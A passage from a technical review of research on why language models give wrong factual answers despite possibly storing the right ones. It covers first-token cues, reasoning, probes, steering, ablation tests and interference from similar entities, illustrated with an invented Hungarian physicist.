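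The cue corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors, and between 40 and 50 per cent in all but the three weakest models. It also made some correct answers wrong, about 4 to 5 per cent in the largest models. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model. In Llama 3.1, the model's own most likely wrong token also lowered accuracy, while a generic opening such as "Given the question, my answer is:" made almost no difference. The benefit therefore depends on which token is given. This is consistent with the cue helping the model find a stored fact, but also with it simply narrowing the options.

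The correct token's rank before the cue better indicates what the model had already stored. The figures are averages over the 16 models.

| Rank of the correct first token | Share of errors | Corrected by the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 6% |
| 2 to 5 | 22% | 66% |
| 6 to 50 | 30% | 51% |
| 51 to 1,000 | 27% | 38% |
| Below 1,000 | 14% | 30% |

In the first row the model had already begun correctly and went wrong later, so the cue changed nothing. The steady fall after that could mean that the model stores some facts more strongly than others. Guessing could produce the same fall, because a model relying on general patterns would rank the beginnings of typical answers high and complete them in typical ways. The cue still corrects 30 per cent of errors where the correct beginning ranked below 1,000, and these corrections are the hardest to explain by a stored fact that was narrowly outranked.

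A rough comparison between studies also suggests that guessing plays a part, at least in small models. By Calderon and colleagues' measure, Gemma 3 1B encodes only about 13 per cent of the facts it does not know, yet supplying the first token corrects 33 per cent of its errors. The questions differ, and trivia answers may be easier to store than details from Wikipedia, but if the cue worked only on stored facts, the second figure would probably not be so much larger.

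Sok and colleagues checked for guessing using what they call a crossed-cue control. They took questions where the correct first token was outside the most likely tokens that together held 95 per cent of the model's probability. They paired questions with the same type of answer and gave the model each question with the first token of its own answer and, separately, with the first token of its partner's. For example, if the answers were Paris and London, the model had to continue each question from "P" and from "L". The researchers matched pairs so that the model gave both first tokens similar probabilities, which differed by a factor of at most 2.7 in the main comparison.

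If the cue only supplied information, the model should continue the correct and incorrect openings with equal confidence. Each opening made it abandon its original answer on most questions, at about the same rate. But it continued the correct opening more confidently 60 to 67 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. Confidence was measured by how concentrated the model's probabilities were over the rest of the answer. Choosing the more confident continuation gave between a third and two-thirds of the accuracy gain from the correct cue.

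If the model always preferred the correct opening when it had some trace of the fact and had no preference otherwise, a rate of 60 to 67 per cent would mean that it had a trace in only about 20 to 33 per cent of cases. Even this may be an overestimate, because the matching equalises the first token but not the whole answer. "Sz" could lead to a confident continuation because Hungarian cities suit a Hungarian physicist, even if the model has stored no fact about her. When Sok and colleagues repeated the comparison for Llama 3.1 8B with finer answer types, such as cities matched with cities, the preference became only slightly weaker. The control makes it unlikely that all the corrections are pure guesses, but it does not show how many of them are stored facts.

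The strength of the model's own wrong answer is more direct evidence about interference. For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers tried all 36 letters and digits as the first character, without using the correct answer. Where the model had begun with the wrong character, the correct one led to a more confident continuation than the typical alternative 83 per cent of the time, but it beat the model's own choice only 40 per cent of the time. Something in the weights firmly supports these wrong answers. It could be a neighbour's fact, a popular answer or a misconception, but the researchers did not test which.

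Sok and colleagues also compared the cue with sampled reasoning. The model wrote out its reasoning 16 times, and a question counted as solved if any of the 16 answers was right. For Llama 3.1 8B, this solved 77 per cent of the errors that the cue corrected, against 59 per cent of all errors. The researchers treat success in this test as a sign that the model encodes the fact and credit the criterion to Calderon and colleagues, who instead measure encoding from the original text and deliberately exclude thinking. This matters because 16 attempts give the model more chances to guess correctly. If each attempt had a 5 per cent chance of a correct guess, 16 independent attempts would solve 56 per cent of the questions. The cue and sampled reasoning tend to correct the same errors, but this would happen whether the facts were stored or the answers were easy to guess.

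### Thinking before answering

Thinking is a cleaner test of storage than a cue in that the model writes its own hints, so it gets no outside information about the answer. But thinking also lets the model infer facts it never stored, which makes it a worse test in that respect.

Calderon and colleagues found that, in models trained to think, thinking recovers 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that the model encodes but does not recall directly. They found a much lower figure for facts the model does not encode, though the paper gives it as 5 to 15 per cent in one place and 5 to 20 per cent in another. They considered three explanations. Thinking might only make the eight answers more varied, so that one is more likely to be right, or it might let the model infer the answer, or it might help the model find the stored fact.

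More varied answers can raise the number of questions a model gets right at least once, but not the number it gets right nearly every time. In the models trained to think, both numbers rose with thinking. In the Gemma 3 models, which thought only because the prompt asked them to, the first rose and the second fell, which looks more like the effect of more varied guesses. The benefit of thinking may therefore depend on training, although the model families differ in other ways too.

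Inference is harder to rule out. Calderon and colleagues describe how a model could infer where Oasis played its first show from the facts that the band came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a well-known club there in the 1990s that hosted new bands. They argue that inference should help with unencoded facts as well, and that simple facts don't need it. But a model that encodes the venue has probably also stored more of the surrounding facts, so inference should work better for encoded facts. Recall of the stored fact is the more natural explanation for a gap this wide, though it may not explain all of it.

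*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) examines what written thoughts contribute by comparing the same model weights with reasoning switched on and off, sampling up to 100 answers per question. Reasoning raised the share of questions with at least one right answer at every number of samples, and nearly doubled it in some cases for Qwen3-32B. Questions that need several steps did not benefit more than simple ones.

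Part of the gain did not depend on what the model wrote. When the researchers replaced the thoughts of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, a set of hard factual questions, still rose from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent. A single copy of the phrase helped less, so the extra length matters, not just the switch to reasoning mode. On that benchmark, the benefit increased up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined. The model apparently uses the extra tokens for more internal computation, which would give it more chances to complete a lookup that fails the first time.

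But meaningless text never helped as much as real thoughts. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had mentioned while thinking, removed statements that linked an answer to the question, and gave the model the remaining list with reasoning switched off. The list helped much more than filler of the same length. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model first named Jitari Malla. With filler it named the seventh king, and with its own list of the other kings it correctly named Birendra.

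The example also shows that hints are hard to separate from inferences. A list of the first nine kings rules out nine wrong answers, including the seventh king, whose name closely resembles the correct one. The filter also left the correct answer in the list wherever the model had mentioned it in another role. The model supplied all of this information itself, so neither point affects whether the information was in the weights, but both affect the explanation of why the model hadn't given the answer before. Related facts might move the key closer to the stored one, as the original page does in the calculation above, or they might suppress a competing answer by identifying it as the answer to a different question.

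Thinking can also lead the model away from the answer. Gekhman and colleagues used web searches to check the facts in the model's thoughts. On SimpleQA Verified, 41 per cent of attempts without a false fact gave the right answer, compared with 26 per cent of those with one. On EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions about people, places and works, the figures were 71 and 32 per cent. Hard questions make both false facts and wrong answers more likely, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, and a smaller difference remained. If a model thinking about Tarvasy first recalled that she won a prize that actually went to the chemist, this could well make it more likely to answer Debrecen. The researchers did not test whether the false facts belonged to similar entities, and a key that is wrong from the start could produce both the false fact and the wrong answer without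 one causing the other.

A fact that a model fails to recall even with thinking may still be stored in its weights. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models do not by default recall facts as well as they can, that explicitly asking them to think step by step improves recall, and that reinforcement learning can improve it further. Recovery rates such as 40 to 65 per cent therefore depend partly on how well a model has learned to retrieve stored facts.

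### One fact, several tasks

All these tests change the task. Success at one task, whether continuing a page, answering a question, completing a word or choosing from a list, is evidence about another only if both use the same stored fact. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that they do.

One study tested 105 published copies of OLMo 3 7B, saved during training, on 230 facts such as capitals and company headquarters. It asked for the facts in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false judgements. If all formats drew on one store, a fact that the model can retrieve in one format should also be available in every other format it has learned to handle. In 48 per cent of the 1,031 cases where the study could test this, the fact was not available. For the 32-billion-parameter version of the model, the figure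 was 50 per cent.

A single store could still produce such results if some formats need a fact to be stored more strongly than others do. Choosing Szeged from four options is easier than producing it unaided, so the model could get a weakly stored fact right in the first format and wrong in the second. This would also explain why facts that emerged first in formats where the model generates the answer usually carried over to the other formats, but not the other way round.

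Elhelo and colleagues' second experiment is harder to explain in this way. For each combination of a fact and a format, they searched for a small set of neurons and attention heads that the model needs only for that combination. On questions about the official languages of countries, switching off the sets they found in OLMo 2 7B reduced accuracy on the targeted combination by 29 to 89 per cent. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8 per cent. Separate copies of each fact would produce this result, but so would a shared copy with a separate connection to each format, because cutting one connection would also harm only one combination.

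On either reading, a model can complete Tarvasy's Wikipedia page but fail an open question about her, even when no rival fact interferes. Thinking seems to draw on several of these pathways at once. When Elhelo and colleagues removed the components for the format they were testing, step-by-step reasoning recovered most of the lost accuracy. When they removed the components for other formats, step-by-step reasoning lost more accuracy than direct answering did.

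The same result complicates the deletion test for interference. Elhelo and colleagues point out that editing a fact in one format may leave it intact in others. If researchers delete the chemist's birthplace only for open questions and the model still gives Debrecen as the physicist's birthplace, the error could come from a version of the chemist's fact that they did not delete.

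## Reading the correct answer from the model's internal states

Cues, sampled reasoning and reworded questions all change the model's task. Researchers who have the weights can instead keep the question unchanged and look for the right answer in the activations while the model produces the wrong one. If the model gives Debrecen as Ilona Tarvasy's birthplace but one of its internal vectors clearly indicates the correct answer, Szeged, the model has probably stored the fact. The usual tool is a probe, which is easy to train but whose results are easy to misinterpret.

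### Training a probe and checking it

Researchers start with questions whose answers they know. They run the model on each one, save the vector from a chosen layer and token position, and fit a small classifier, called a probe, to the saved vectors. The model's weights do not change. The probe is usually linear, so it multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the products and turns the sum into a probability. The researchers repeat this for every layer, choose the layer whose probe scores best on a small separate set of questions, and report that probe's score on questions not used in any earlier step.

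An attribute probe takes the vector for the question alone and picks Tarvasy's birthplace from several cities. A truth probe takes the vector the model computes after reading the question with a proposed answer, and estimates whether that answer is right. If an attribute probe reliably picks Szeged, the vector contains information pointing to Szeged. But a truth probe can reject Debrecen just because the model's state reflects uncertainty, even if that state contains no information pointing to Szeged.

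Neither kind of probe can be judged by its score on the training questions. With 4,096 numbers per vector, a linear classifier can fit almost any set of yes-or-no labels on about 4,000 vectors, even random ones. The test questions therefore have to be new, and preferably the subjects too. A probe trained on a question about Tarvasy's workplace may have learned to link her vector with Szeged, in which case the link comes from the probe's training and not from the model. Testing on new relations is stricter still, because a truth probe that was trained on birthplaces and also works for record labels must rely on something more general than how the model represents cities.

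Researchers can also train the same probe on the same vectors with shuffled labels. Any accuracy this control probe achieves on new questions comes from the set-up, for example from a short list of candidates. If a probe on a much smaller model, which almost certainly never stored Tarvasy's birthplace, also favours Szeged, both probes are probably inferring it from her name. The main results below rely on shuffled labels or comparisons with the same model's output, so they don't fully rule out this kind of inference.

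In the earlier associative memory, when the chemist's fact caused an error, Szeged was almost always the runner-up. An attribute probe that compares Szeged with eight random cities would pick it nearly every time, because the eight would include Debrecen in less than 1 per cent of cases. In the crowded memory with 1,000 dimensions, the correct city's median rank on errors was about seventh, and the probe would pick a city in seventh place about 95 per cent of the time. It would pick a city that the memory never stored one time in nine. So an attribute probe should be good at detecting whether a fact was stored, but its result would look much the same whether the error came from one neighbouring fact, many unrelated facts or a popular answer.

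### Traces of the right answer behind a wrong one

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue: Why LLMs Hallucinate Answers They Can Decode*, ran almost exactly this comparison. (Sok and colleagues' study of first-token cues has the same main title.) They tested eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 500 questions from PopQA, a public set of factual questions. When a model did not rank the correct answer's first token highest, they checked whether its middle layers favoured that token over the first tokens of up to eight other answers to the same type of question.

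The trained probe found the right token in 27 to 31 per cent of the failures. A control probe, trained on candidates labelled correct at random, found it in 10 to 15 per cent, close to the one in nine expected by chance. If the trained probe always found the right token when the internal states held a trace of it, and otherwise did no better than the control, roughly 16 to 23 per cent of the failures contained such a trace. The models answered only 14 to 28 per cent of the questions correctly, so they plausibly never stored many of the facts they got wrong.

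How often the correct answer can be read depends on the method. The logit lens, which uses the model's own output layer to translate an internal vector into vocabulary tokens, found the right token in 23 to 42 per cent of the failures. A version with a fitted correction for each layer found it in 33 to 43 per cent. All three methods agreed on only 10 to 16 per cent of the failures. Ruscio and Thompson therefore treat readability as relative to the method used, not as a belief of the model.

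Even with the shuffled-label control, the probe could favour the correct answer when the vector encodes only the country. The competing answers came from the same relation, but not necessarily from the same country, so a vector that encoded only "Hungarian" would favour Szeged over Lima and Oslo. The control probe would not detect this because it had no real answers to learn from. Pécs and Miskolc would be better competitors because they are also Hungarian.

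Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used a truth probe and gave "hidden knowledge" a definition that can be measured. For a question $q$, they form every pair $\Omega$ of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible wrong answer $\tilde a$. The knowledge that a scoring method $S$ reveals is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big].$$

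An external method uses only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability that it produces the answer or that it replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. An internal method can also use the model's activations. The model has hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a significantly higher average $K$ than the best external one. Both answers in a pair respond to the same question, so the probe can't benefit from detecting general doubt about the question, as ordinary truth probes can.

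The study tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, chosen because the answers are hard to guess. For each question it collected 1,000 sampled answers, adding the model's top answer and the correct one if they were missing. A probe of the model's internal states ranked the answers better than every external method for all three models and all four relations. The average relative gap was 40 per cent, ranging from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. The best external method was always to ask the model whether an answer was true, which suggests that models can recognise some correct answers they fail to produce.

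One example from Gekhman and colleagues looks a lot like interference. Asked which company makes the Volvo B58, Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.012. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The probe ranked both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all four wrong ones, although the highest probability it gave was only 0.465. The model therefore seems to have stored the manufacturer, and a stored fact about the BMW engine is the likely cause of the error. They did not test this by removing that fact.

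In 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. Resampling would have classified these facts as missing.

Luck probably explains only a small part of the 9 per cent. That figure is about a sixth of the questions with no correct sample, which random scores would achieve if each question had only five different wrong answers. With 1,000 samples of authors or spouses, there were probably many more. The probe's training doesn't seem to explain the result either. The probe learned mostly by comparing the model's top answer, when that was correct, with a wrong answer sampled at a high temperature. If it had merely learned to prefer likely answers, it would rank an answer that the model never produces near the bottom.

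It is harder to rule out that the probe simply scores real names higher. The correct record label is a real company, while some of the sampled answers may be garbled or not name a real label. Adding the correct answer from another question about record labels to the candidates would show whether the probe links the right label to this artist.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, had already found that correct answers could be decoded from the internal states of models that gave wrong ones. They used a probe to choose the best of 30 sampled answers, which can only recover a correct answer if the model samples it. Gekhman and colleagues found that choosing among 1,000 samples with their probe raised accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent on average. Accuracy would have risen to 32.0 per cent if the correct answer had been added to the candidates whenever it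 was missing.

### Failures early and late in recall

A trace of the correct answer in one layer can also show which step of the lookup failed. Yu and colleagues applied the logit lens to the enrichment step, at the last token of the subject's name. They used about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank prompts and three older models with 6 to 7 billion parameters. If the correct answer did not reach the top 1 per cent of the vocabulary in any layer's MLP output at that position, they classed the error as an enrichment failure, and otherwise as an extraction failure.

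| Model | Accuracy | Errors with too little attribute information (enrichment) | Errors in selecting the attribute (extraction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 50% | 22% | 78% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 25% | 30% | 70% |
| GPT-J 6B | 27% | 67% | 33% |

The threshold is too loose for these columns to be read as "not stored" and "stored but lost". An answer passes if it ranks in the top 1 per cent of Llama-2's vocabulary, which is 320 tokens, in at least one of 32 layers. If the layers were independent, a random token would pass 28 per cent of the time. They are not independent, which lowers the figure, but correct answers are not random tokens, and a popular city could easily pass for a person whose birthplace the model never stored. Prompts about invented people would show how often this happens.

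To check that the two groups fail in different places, Yu and colleagues added random noise to the subject's input vectors and kept the cases where the noise made the model prefer the correct answer to its original wrong one. They then swapped individual internal states between the runs with and without noise to see which ones mattered. These were mostly the outputs of early MLPs at the subject for enrichment failures, and of late attention heads just before the answer for extraction failures.

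Extraction failures gave way more easily. About 55 per cent of the noise samples reversed the model's preference, against 14 per cent for enrichment failures. The researchers take this to mean that the model had already retrieved the right answer and was one step from selecting it. That is plausible, but noise that wiped out everything specific to the subject would also leave something like a coin toss between the two answers. (They also write that models are less certain about enrichment failures, though their own table shows slightly higher uncertainty for extraction failures.)

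The association between subject and answer is more suggestive. Yu and colleagues measured it by the overlap of the two input vectors, which in extraction failures averaged 1.69 for the wrong answer and 1.17 for the correct one. Crosstalk from another fact about the same person would produce a strong link between the subject and a wrong attribute, but so would repeated co-occurrence of the two names in the training text.

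Later work complicates the idea that selection goes wrong in late attention. Ruscio and Thompson looked for pairs of prompts that asked the same question in different formats, where the model answered only one correctly. They then copied activations from the successful run into the failing one. Copying the whole vector entering the last quarter of the layers made the model choose the right first token in 56 to 89 per cent of cases, compared with at most 12 per cent when the vector came from a successful prompt about a different fact. Copying only the outputs of the late MLPs worked in 50 to 90 per cent of cases, and copying only those of the late attention layers worked in 24 to 64 per cent, but the attention result was clearly better than its control in only two of the eight models. Each model had only 18 to 45 pairs. Still, the difference between a successful format and a failing one is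 specific to the fact, and MLPs seem to carry at least as much of it as attention does.

### Labelling errors first and repairing them afterwards

Simhi, Herzig and Belinkov use the six-attempt test of knowledge described earlier to label errors before they look inside the model. Simhi and colleagues changed prompts to provoke errors and found that models then got 4 to 24 per cent of the known facts wrong. Error rates were highest when the prompt contained wrong answers to other questions.

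They then began each prompt with an instruction to be entirely factual and precise regardless of any issues in the text. This corrected between 9 and 51 per cent of the errors on known facts, depending on the model and the prompt, but only 0.8 to 3.2 per cent of the errors on facts the model had missed in all six attempts. The gap supports the labels, but it is not very surprising. The model answers the known questions correctly under almost any neutral prompt, so an instruction that weakens the effect of the misleading text should bring many of those answers back.

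Steering acts on the activations directly. Researchers compute a direction $d$ that separates cases with right answers from cases with wrong ones, often as the difference between the two average activations, and add it to the activation $v$ while the model is answering:

$$v' = v + \alpha d ,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs*, worked out where this is best done. Adding the direction to the output of attention layers worked well, while adding it to the main running vector damaged the model's general command of language. They steered only on questions for which at least four of five sampled answers were right, so this study cannot compare known with unknown facts.

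Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) found in *HACK* that steering reduced errors on known facts by up to 22 per cent and errors on unknown facts by less than 8 per cent. They reason that steering adds no facts, so it can succeed only if the model already has the answer. This is nearly right, but steering that changes the answer also gives the model another guess, and some of the unknown facts may be stored too weakly to appear in a handful of attempts. Those two effects could account for the corrected errors on unknown facts.

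When steering fails to correct an error, that is much weaker evidence about whether the model stores the fact. Even in the best case, steering left most errors on known facts uncorrected, so the model may still store the fact. Steering is also poorly suited to finding interference. It uses one direction for all questions, but the fact that interferes with recalling Tarvasy's birthplace differs from the one that interferes with recalling someone else's. A direction could also correct an answer by counteracting a misleading prompt, with no interfering fact involved.

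### Wrong answers that look like recall

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's internal state shows that something is wrong when the model looks up the wrong fact. They gathered about 12,300 prompts built from Wikidata and split the wrong answers by how much they depended on the subject. To measure this, they blocked attention from the subject's tokens to the final position and recorded how far the next-token probabilities shifted. They called an error associated if the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. Their example of an associated error is "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago", since his name often appears with Chicago.

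About 16 per cent of LLaMA-3 8B's errors were of the associated kind. The table gives the AUROC for separating correct answers from each kind of error, where 0.5 is chance.

| Signal | Against unassociated errors | Against associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the vector at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the subject's vector | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
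| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Associated errors resemble correct answers partly because the researchers selected them for their dependence on the subject. But the last-token vectors were also similar, as was the size of the subject's vector in nearly every layer. Unassociated errors had smaller subject vectors and mostly concerned obscure people. One would expect a model to know little about the least visited fifth or so of subjects, and 94 per cent of the answers about Cheang and colleagues' least popular group were unassociated errors, compared with 34 per cent for the most popular group.

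The causal-tracing study by Saynova and colleagues left open whether errors that come from a lookup would look like successful recall inside the model. This evidence suggests that they do. A probe with an AUROC of 0.93 on obscure subjects is therefore probably responding to familiarity or the strength of the lookup, much as the known-entity features do, and would be of little use for detecting confident errors about famous people.

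The labels do not show whether the model stored the correct answer. Such a model surely stores Obama's birthplace, but the study did not check whether the model could produce the correct answer for each associated error. If the physicist's name triggers the chemist's facts, "Debrecen" may depend heavily on the subject's tokens even though the model never stored Szeged. Many correct answers must also fall below the average used as the threshold, so some "unassociated" errors depend on the subject as much as ordinary recall does.

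The findings of Cheang and colleagues and of Gekhman and colleagues can both be true. A probe may fail to classify "Chicago" as a false answer for Obama's birthplace when its score is compared with those of answers to thousands of other questions, and still score Honolulu higher than Chicago when the two are compared as answers to the same question. Running the within-question ranking on the associated errors alone would be a good experiment.

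*Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory* (Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete, 2026) describes the difference between a fact the model has stored but fails to recall and one it never stored in terms of attractor basins, the regions around stored states in the Hopfield networks discussed earlier. If the model has stored a fact, its hidden state should settle in that fact's basin. The state can fail to settle there because something else pulls it away or because the basin doesn't exist.

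In one experiment, researchers taught Qwen2.5-3B invented codes for 1,600 invented identifiers, so that they knew exactly what the model had stored. They averaged the final-layer vectors over several wordings to find the centre of each fact's basin, then measured the distance from a new question's vector to the nearest centre. (They call this distance the margin, but it is unrelated to the margin between two answers' scores.) The vectors for questions the model answered correctly lay less than 32 units away, and those for questions about identifiers it had never seen lay more than 104 units away. A distance threshold could catch every code the model made up for an unseen identifier without rejecting any correct answers. A threshold on output uncertainty would have had to reject 99.5 per cent of the correct answers to catch every made-up code.

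The separation was also perfect on 196 ordinary factual questions without extra training. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around common falsehoods, the AUROC fell to 0.858.

The interference in these experiments came from the prompt, which gave one code while the model's weights held another. The experiments therefore test a conflict between memory and context, not between two stored facts. In these conflicts, the hidden state lay about 102 units from the nearest centre, almost as far as for an identifier without a code, so distance alone barely distinguishes a disturbed fact from a missing one. The nearest centre still belonged to the right identifier in 96 per cent of the conflicts, but nobody can check that for a real fact without first seeing the model recall it.

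Even when a fact was missing, the state sometimes settled instead of wandering. Of 60 questions about unseen identifiers, 31 ended in the basin of another identifier's code, and the model was more confident about those than about the other 29. This is the third case in the toy table, where a stored fact supplies the answer and there is no correct fact for it to block.

### Removing the rival

These methods all look for the right answer or classify the wrong one, but showing that crosstalk caused the error requires the deletion test described earlier. For Tarvasy, researchers would have to isolate the chemist's contribution to Debrecen's score, remove it and check whether the model then answers Szeged. As a control, they would remove a randomly chosen contribution of the same size, which should leave the error in place.

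It matters that they remove the chemist's fact and not the word "Debrecen". Suppose a general pattern for Hungarian scientists gives Debrecen 0.5, the chemist's fact adds 0.1, the physicist's own fact gives Szeged 0.4, and Budapest gets 0.3. Without the chemist's fact, Debrecen still scores 0.5 and wins, so her fact did not cause the error. Banning the word "Debrecen" makes Szeged the answer, which could be mistaken for proof of interference from the chemist. It shows only that the right answer was the runner-up, which is true of many errors where the model has stored the fact.

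Ruscio and Thompson came closest on ordinary factual questions, but they intervened on the model's support for particular words. At the last step before the output, they set the support for the winning wrong token to the level that the strongest rival typically has when the model answers correctly. This made the first token of the correct answer win in only 2.6 to 7.6 per cent of the failures. Raising the support for the correct token to its usual level in successful answers worked in 83 to 92 per cent, while a random push of the same size worked in less than 1 per cent.

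The small effect of weakening the rival suggests that in most of these errors, the correct answer did not narrowly lose to a single strong rival. In the toy memory, removing Debrecen would have restored Szeged in nearly all the errors caused by the chemist. But the failures in this experiment include facts the models never stored, which the edit could not recover, and the edit often weakened the rival without removing it.

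Raising the correct token had a large effect, but this doesn't show that the model had stored the fact, because the researchers supplied the answer. The same treatment would probably have made the model name Pécs. It worked somewhat better on failures where no reading method had found a trace of the correct answer than on the others. Ruscio and Thompson say that the edit shows what is sufficient at the output but doesn't identify the cause earlier in the model's computation. Even with the right first token, only 30 to 38 per cent of the full answers were correct.

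They also tested whether a general preference for common words explained the failures. The model's average state already favoured the winning wrong token in 67 to 82 per cent of the failures, and this preference was related to token frequency. Removing the direction associated with frequency restored the correct token in only 1.7 to 5.4 per cent of the failures. A preference for common words may contribute to many of these errors, but it seldom causes them on its own.

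Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, used a design closer to the ideal. For each of 25 facts, they put a falsehood in the prompt for Minerva-7B, an Italian–English model. When the prompt took the falsehood for granted and asked about something else, the model went along with it for 18 of the 25 facts. They then examined 25 cases in which the model repeated the falsehood although the correct answer ranked high in its internal states. In each case they found the internal direction for the false word and removed it from the activations in a band of later layers.

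| What the researchers removed or weakened | Where the rival came from | How often the correct answer returned |
|---|---|---|
| Ruscio and Thompson: support for the winning wrong token | Unknown | 2.6–7.6% of failures (first token only) |
| Davide and Collovà: direction of the false word | The prompt | 11 of 25 cases |
| Davide and Collovà: a random direction, an unrelated word or the correct word | The prompt | 0 of 25 cases each |
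| Davide and Collovà: direction found by a truth probe | The prompt | None |

The contrast between 11 and zero is unlikely to be chance, and the two people who judged the answers did not know which edit had produced each one. The correct answers must have come from the weights, because the prompt contained only the falsehood. This is good evidence that a competing answer can block a stored fact. But the experiment covered only one model and 25 cases, and the competing answer was in the prompt. A misleading prompt probably acts through attention to particular words, while the chemist's fact would act through overlapping keys, so the result does not apply directly to the chemist's case.

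The truth probe could tell true from false with 77 per cent accuracy at an early layer, but removing its direction did not restore any correct answers. Davide and Collovà conclude that a model may not use information that a probe can read. Their warning is fair, although a direction for truth in general was never likely to restore one particular fact. Ruscio and Thompson found that removing the correct token's direction at the layer where it was most readable lowered that token's final margin by 1.4 to 3.5 points, compared with less than 0.1 for a random direction. At least some readable traces therefore seem to affect the output, though Ruscio and Thompson note that the choice of cases in that test still needs checking.

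A proper removal test would need better controls than a random direction. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) illustrates this with an experiment that switched off individual attention heads in GPT-2 small. On held-out data, switching off the five selected heads had a larger effect than switching off random heads or other heads from the same layers. The evidence that this effect was specific to the task was weak ($p = 0.078$), and it was weaker still in a larger rerun ($p = 0.274$).

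For Tarvasy, this means locating the chemist's contribution with some wordings of the question and testing its removal with others. After the removal, the model should still name Debrecen for other people born there. Comparing against a random removal doesn't rule out that the correct city ranked second by chance, since the general pattern may put Szeged second for any Hungarian physicist. Researchers should therefore also remove the winning neighbour's contribution for people whose birthplaces the model cannot have stored, and count how often the right city appears anyway.

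Even this design would fail if the crosstalk were diffuse, with many facts each interfering a little. Removing any one fact would make almost no difference, and removing many at once would help regardless of which were chosen. In the toy memory with 1,000 dimensions, deleting a random half of the other people's facts would cut the error rate from 53 to about 12 per cent, so the random control would also restore most of the lost right answers.

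## Whether the wrong answer belongs to a similar entity

Before researchers can remove an interfering fact, they have to know which entity it belongs to, and the wrong answer can help identify that entity. If a model gives Debrecen as Ilona Tarvasy's birthplace, the likely source is the chemist from Debrecen with almost the same name. To apply this reasoning systematically, researchers choose each subject's neighbours in advance and then count how often the wrong answer is true of a neighbour.

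*FactNet* (2026), a large multilingual collection of facts, includes a rough count of this kind. Models answered questions such as "When was Albert Einstein born?" without documents. They confused entities, for example related ones with similar names, in 34 per cent of the wrong answers. In 28 per cent they gave the wrong date, such as a date of death for a date of birth, which resembles the gating failures of the small transformers. Another 24 per cent distorted a value, and the remaining 14 per cent included inventions with no clear source. The 34 per cent figure is weak evidence of crosstalk unless we know how often a guess would land on a related entity's value.

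### Choosing the neighbours

Researchers can define neighbours by similar names, such as Tarvasy and Tarnasy, or by shared attributes, as with two Hungarian physicists of the same generation. Crosstalk, however, depends on how much the entities' keys overlap inside the model, so names and attributes matter only as far as the keys reflect them.

In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) show a way to measure how close entities are inside a model. They entered each sentence twice, so that the vector for a name could also reflect the words after it. They then took the vector at the last token of each name and checked whether the vectors for one entity clustered apart from those for others. Where several entities share a name, the separation score for Llama-2 7B rose from 0.38 at layer 0 to 0.87 at layer 8. For example, the vectors for the country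 Georgia and the US state Georgia were mixed together at layer 0 and clearly separate by layer 8.

The choice of layer changes who counts as a neighbour. At layer 0, neighbours are mostly people with similar names, and a few layers later they are people the model represents as similar. The relevant layer is the one where the lookup happens. The number of dimensions also matters. Sakata and colleagues found that even random vectors score almost perfectly with enough dimensions, so they compressed all vectors to 20 dimensions before comparing them.

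### How often a guess would match

Suppose a model gets 1,000 birthplaces wrong, 800 of Hungarian scientists and 200 of Austrian ones, and 240 of the wrong answers match the birthplace of the nearest neighbour. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) A model that only guessed would also produce some matches, because guesses and real birthplaces both concentrate on big cities. If $p(y)$ is the share of wrong answers that name city $y$, and $q(y)$ is the share of neighbours born there, the expected match rate is

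$$\sum_y p(y)\,q(y).$$

Suppose Budapest makes up 37.6 per cent of both the wrong answers and the similar entities' correct answers, Vienna makes up 9.4 per cent of both, and the rest are spread thinly over hundreds of towns. A wrong answer would then match a similar entity's correct answer by chance about 15 per cent of the time ($0.376^2 + 0.094^2$).

Guessing would therefore produce about 150 matches, with a standard deviation of 11. The observed 240 is eight standard deviations higher, so the excess is clear. But matches are only 1.6 times as common as they would be under guessing (24 against 15 per cent), so a single matching error favours crosstalk over guessing by 1.6 to 1.

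The excess also lets us estimate how many matches come from the neighbours. If a neighbour's fact causes a share $m$ of the errors and the others match at the guessing rate, then $m + 0.15(1-m) = 0.24$, and $m$ is about 0.106. That means a neighbour's fact caused about 106 of the matches, and the other 134, more than half, are coincidences.

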